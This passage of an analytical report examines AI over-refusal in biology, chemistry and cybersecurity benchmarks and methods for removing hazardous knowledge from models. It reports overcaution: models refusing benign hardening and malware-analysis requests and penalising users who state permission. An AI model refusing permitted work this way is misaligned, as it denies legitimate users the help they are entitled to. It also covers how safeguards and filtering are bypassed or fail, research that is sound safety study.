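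The kind of material tested cannot explain every difference between the results. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts but 91.5% of the *RefusalBench* prompts about human proteins. No sensible blocking rule would produce both results. The researchers may have accessed the model in different ways, or one of the tests may have counted failed responses as refusals. A single surprising score is therefore worth checking with a second test before anyone bases a policy on it.

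Tests with isolated prompts may also understate how much work is lost in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from earlier conversations. A scientist can therefore trigger a block with a harmless question if an attached paper contains a passage that the classifiers flag. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has answered, so users pay even when the block is a mistake.

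### Chemistry and cybersecurity

Chemistry again has the least evidence. BioTIER does not yet cover it, and OpenAI's table of severe, dual-use and benign scores is for biology. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a test of laboratory chemistry skills, found that Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including benign chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. The chemical risk of a request did not reliably predict whether a model would refuse it.

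In cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 real examples from a US competition in which college students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Anthropic's list counts malware analysis as benign, so refusing it would be an error even by that standard.

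Models refused more often when users said they had permission to do the work. An attacker can make the same claim, which is a good reason to give it little weight, but treating it as a warning sign penalises honest users for explaining themselves.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, blame much of the over-restriction on topic bans and on taxonomies that consider only offensive use. They propose assessing each request by five features:

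- how much it contributes to an offensive action;
- how risky that action is;
- how technically complex the work is;
- how much it benefits defenders;
- how often legitimate users are likely to need it.

The last two features take into account the downsides of blocking, which a list of attack techniques leaves out. Linder and colleagues report that their framework resolves inconsistencies in how current models behave. This could help users predict what a model will do, but a consistent rule can still block too much or too little.

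### Separating the categories from everything else

None of these tests can provide evidence that finer categories reduce lost work, because none changes only the number of categories while keeping the model, its training and the restricted area the same. OpenAI changed both the model and its safety training between Sol and Astra. Anthropic's August revision of Fable 5's biology classifier changed the rules, the training data and the restricted area together.

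Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closer, since SecureBio tested the same model twice within weeks. In May the model itself refused requests, and by July almost all refusals came from a filter around it. The filter evidently improved the balance between missed hazards and lost work, but the test doesn't show how many categories Google sorts requests into. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with and without Daybreak Blue also uses a single model, but it varies what vetted users may do, not how finely OpenAI divides the field.

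The academic tests vary other things, with *RefusalBench* changing the target of the research and *Defensive Refusal Bias* comparing different wordings of the same request. Even the components of a safeguard are hard to test separately. LatchBio acknowledges in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that *BioSecBench-Refusal* could not distinguish the classifiers' performance from that of the rest of the system.

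A fair comparison would also have to control for each classifier's cutoff, which is how strong the evidence must be before it blocks a request. Suppose a classifier with three categories catches 90% of hazardous requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, while one with 30 categories catches 80% and wrongly blocks 2%. The finer categories may not explain the difference, because raising the first classifier's cutoff might have produced the same result.

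An AI company could run the missing experiment by training two classifiers on the same examples, which experts have already sorted into detailed categories. It would train the first on the detailed labels and the second on a few broad labels made by merging them, without changing which examples are restricted. With both cutoffs set to catch the same share of hazardous requests, any difference in the number of harmless requests wrongly blocked would be due to the granularity of the labels. Training need not take long, since Anthropic has retrained a classifier in under an hour, and a company that already uses a detailed taxonomy should have most of the labels.

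## Whether a skill can be removed without harming related skills

A company that finds its classifier too strict can revise the rules within weeks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. Keeping a skill out of the model itself is harder to undo. If a company leaves material it considers hazardous out of the training data, a mistake in defining what is hazardous normally lasts until the company trains again.

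Someone who gets past a classifier can reach the hazardous knowledge the model still has, but a model that never acquired that knowledge can reveal much less. This advantage may justify removal despite its drawbacks. People disagree about what else the model loses. If dangerous virology and vaccine research draw on the same facts, no method can remove the first and leave the second intact.

Developers have three main ways to remove knowledge, and each starts from a definition of the hazardous material. In data filtering, the developer scores each document in the training data and leaves out those above a cutoff. The definition may be a list of words, a written rule or a set of labelled examples. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further on two collections of text, one covering what the model should lose and the other what it should keep. In the third method, the developer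 reserves some of the model's internal units for a hazardous category, steers what the model learns from that category's text into those units, and can delete them afterwards.

None of these definitions can separate harmful from legitimate uses as well as a good blocking rule can. A training document comes with no user or request, so the developer has to sort it mainly by subject. A paper on how a virus spreads goes into the same category whether the model would later have used it to help a vaccine designer or an attacker.

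### Early unlearning results

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with WMDP in 2024. The method lowered Yi-34B's biology score almost to the level of guessing, while the treated models kept nearly all of their average score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. But there were losses in subjects closely related to the targeted skills. Zephyr-7B mostly kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a nurse or a network administrator might need. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method had removed too much.

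Average accuracy across MMLU's 57 subjects will usually hide losses in a few related subjects. If a model's accuracy falls by 30 percentage points in two subjects and stays the same in the other 55, the average falls by only about one point. Researchers still use this average. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, describes the standard WMDP evaluation as measuring accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU.

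*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a more revealing measure, the average of three scores for biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology. A 30-point fall in virology alone would lower this average by ten points. The paper also questions whether removal is the right aim, because hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. It proposes instead marking the hazardous sentences in the training text and letting the model learn from them. This should preserve more related knowledge, but a developer still has to decide which sentences to mark, and the protection again depends on how the model behaves.

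### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some with filters and some without. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. To define the hazardous material, they used another AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP project had collected on threat-related biology.

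The strong filter dropped documents that contained enough of these terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and kept some of them, which cut the share removed to 4.96%. The two versions differ only in the last eleventh of training, so comparing them does not fully test broad against narrow filtering.

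Filtering reduced the models' scores on WMDP biology questions to chance when the models could not compare the possible answers. It also lowered their scores on multiple-choice questions, though by less than a leading method applied after training did. O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent harm to unrelated abilities, including commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and performance on the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material.

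The effect on useful biology is harder to judge. The team measured harmless biological knowledge with high-school and college biology questions, and describes the effects on its general tests as minor. It excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap too much with the hazardous ones. The remaining questions reasonably test whether a model still knows basic biology, but they omit the subjects in which a doctor would be most likely to notice a loss.

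The team did not measure how many documents the filters removed wrongly, but judged from random samples that the rate was probably high. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned COVID-19, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flags is outside the target.

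The weak filter removed a report on oil prices, whose loss would do a model little harm. It also removed an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics and a text on making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. Such losses could matter if they remove most of the training data on a rare disease. A test of college biology would probably not detect the resulting gap in knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues took the WMDP biology questions as their target and did not try to settle where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge should lie. That suits an experiment, but a company filtering the data for a real product would have to defend the boundary it chose.

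Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, filtering the data for one model in each pair. At the cutoff they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

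The unfiltered model showed little knowledge of the hazardous material, and the filtered one kept two-thirds of that knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a mild filter can do almost no harm to related skills, but weak evidence that a company could remove the knowledge completely with as little harm. A developer can make the filter stricter by lowering the cutoff, but Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to harmless chemistry and biology.

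Chen and colleagues also found that hazardous content is hard to define in words. Their classifiers included a large model given a written description of the content and a small model trained on labelled examples. The large model did slightly better on artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second check on the real training data, filtering slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. They suggest that a model learns the nuances of harm more easily from examples than from a description, though the artificial documents may also have differed too much from real ones.

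Companies disclose little about how they filter training data for their products. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing details of this stage of training because of competition and copyright concerns. This secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. When a classifier blocks a scientist's request, the scientist can usually see the block and complain, but a scientist using a filtered model may get a poor answer and never learn that the filter caused it.

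### Narrow and broad filters compared

Shilov and colleagues tested a narrow filter against a broad one. They trained small models, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The narrow filter dropped only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. The broad filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those were the most likely to contain some biology. The table compares both filters with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the team's method for confining knowledge to a removable part of the model.

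| Method | Biology removed | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | Least | Worse than with no filter | Slightly better than with no filter |
| Broad filter | More | Worst of the three | Slightly better than with no filter |
| SGTM | Most | Between the two filters | Slightly worse than with no filter |

The filtered models did better on unrelated subjects because the same amount of training covered less material. A company that tested only history and geography would therefore conclude that the broad filter did no harm, or even helped, even though its model had become much worse at medicine.

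The narrower definition gave the better trade-off here, because for any given level of performance in the neighbouring subjects, the narrow filter removed more biology knowledge than the broad one. Supporters of broad categories can cite the fact that the narrow filter left more biology knowledge overall, since a model learns some biology from an article on a disease however the article is labelled.

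The narrow filter still made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environment, although it dropped no articles labelled with those subjects. Shilov and colleagues expected this, because biology helps a model understand medicine. Some of the loss therefore arises because the subjects are related, and it would remain even if every label were correct.

All these results measure how well small models predict text, not whether they can advise a doctor or help an attacker. The models were too small for tests such as WMDP to be meaningful. Biology as a whole is also a far larger target than knowledge of weapons, so filtering out only weapons knowledge might do much less damage to a model's knowledge of medicine.

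Developers can also make a filter finer by removing less of each document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens (words or parts of words), so the harmless parts of a mixed document can stay. The paper acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where a developer mainly wants to control what the user receives rather than what the model knows. It still considers filtering safer, because safeguards added after training are not yet robust enough.

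The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This gives only limited support for defining categories broadly, because knowledge and behaviour differ in more than breadth. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not on tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can display without special knowledge. If they are right, a small set of specialised facts could be a suitable target for filtering.

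### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filtered model still learns from every hazardous document the filter misses, which gives developers a reason to filter broadly. Confinement should reduce this problem. It developed from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which showed how to make chosen regions of a model specialise during training. Once the region reserved for a hazardous skill has begun to specialise, it tends to absorb what the model learns from related text, even when that text is unlabelled.

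Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed documents using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. A developer using this method could define a hazardous skill more narrowly, because a missed document would do less harm. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

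*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several categories. The researchers gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language a removable module each. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. A company could give a vetted biosecurity laboratory the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. Roland and colleagues regard separately trained models for different users as the gold standard of access control, but training them would be prohibitively expensive.

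In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting the module for a field removed knowledge of that field nearly as well as never training on it, and performance on general text stayed close to an ordinary model's. The method worked about as well as filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers withheld half the labels, it removed more of that knowledge than filtering did.

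This is good evidence that a developer can separate distant fields, but weaker evidence that it can separate closely related ones. Removing virology while keeping nuclear physics is not a very hard test. A better test would be whether a model that has lost virology can still help with immunology or the treatment of infections. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The company collaborated on the research but has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

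### Cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5

Cybersecurity may be a case where harmful and useful skills are hard to separate, since a programmer who understands why code is unsafe already has much of the knowledge needed to find a flaw in it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security.

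Anthropic has tried to limit its models' cyber skills during training. ITPro reported that the company actively tried to reduce the cybersecurity performance of Claude Opus 4.7. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, says the company "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. This is a milder step than filtering, because the model could presumably still learn about security from ordinary text and code.

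The model's cyber skills improved substantially anyway, which Anthropic attributes to greater general ability. The table gives the model's results with safeguards off, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash-causing flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts ending in a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
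| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 4.8 had no deliberate cyber training either, so its scores give a rough idea of how much a skill can grow without such training. Between the two models, the share of targets in which the model found a flaw doubled, and the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from two to 99. Withholding practice does not stop a skill from improving as the rest of the model improves.

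The comparison with Mythos 5 is more encouraging for Anthropic's approach. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which defenders need to do, but was well behind at exploiting them. So the two skills may be partly separable. But the models could differ in many ways besides their cyber training. The gap also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried early versions of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and judged them similar to Mythos 5.

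Opus 5 shows no obvious loss in ordinary coding. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, it scored 79.2%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Fable 5. On a multilingual version of the test, Opus 5 scored 89.5% and Fable 5 scored 86.6%. However, Fable 5's scores may understate the underlying model's ability, because its safeguards can interrupt an attempt and pass the work to Opus 4.8. They did so in 26% of its attempts on FrontierBench, another coding benchmark.

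To measure the harm to related skills properly, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model that had been trained on cyber tasks. The second model might be better at writing secure code, for instance, even if both did equally well on general programming. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem with Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left some viral genomes out of its training data. Nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter. A company can use paired models like those of Chen and colleagues to answer the question, at least on a small scale, before deciding whether to restrict a large model.

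Opus 5's weaker exploitation skills may also have allowed a narrower blocking rule. Anthropic lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, and expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic says it allows these searches because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software, but it also calls the classifiers "proportionally less restrictive", which suggests that the model's ability influenced the rule. If so, programmers gained more from the looser rule than they visibly lost from the restricted training.

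### Correcting a badly drawn category

Removable modules offer some of a classifier's flexibility, since a company can turn the virology module back on for a hospital without training a new model. But the company has to define the modules before training. If it later decides it put too much harmless immunology in the virology module, it can restore the whole module or leave it off, but it cannot easily move the immunology out.

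Filtering offers no such switch, and Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because each training run fixes one set of abilities. But correcting a mistake may not require starting again. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* estimates that a developer could train dual-use content back into a filtered model reasonably efficiently. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that material added this late may not work as well as material included from the start. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could instead leave the model unchanged and give trusted users a version connected to a restricted library. This would restore access to facts, but probably not the fluency of a model that had learned the subject.

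Removed knowledge can also return against the developer's wishes, although published tests found filtering and confinement much more durable than unlearning.

The consequences of a filtering mistake also depend on how the company releases the model. If the model stays on the company's own servers, the company can add a classifier to compensate for a filter that removed too little. Once the company publishes an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies or control what safeguards people run with them. The next release can restore knowledge that the filter removed unnecessarily, but any hazardous knowledge the filter missed remains in every copy already downloaded. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to filter broadly, even though their users will lose more of the related science.
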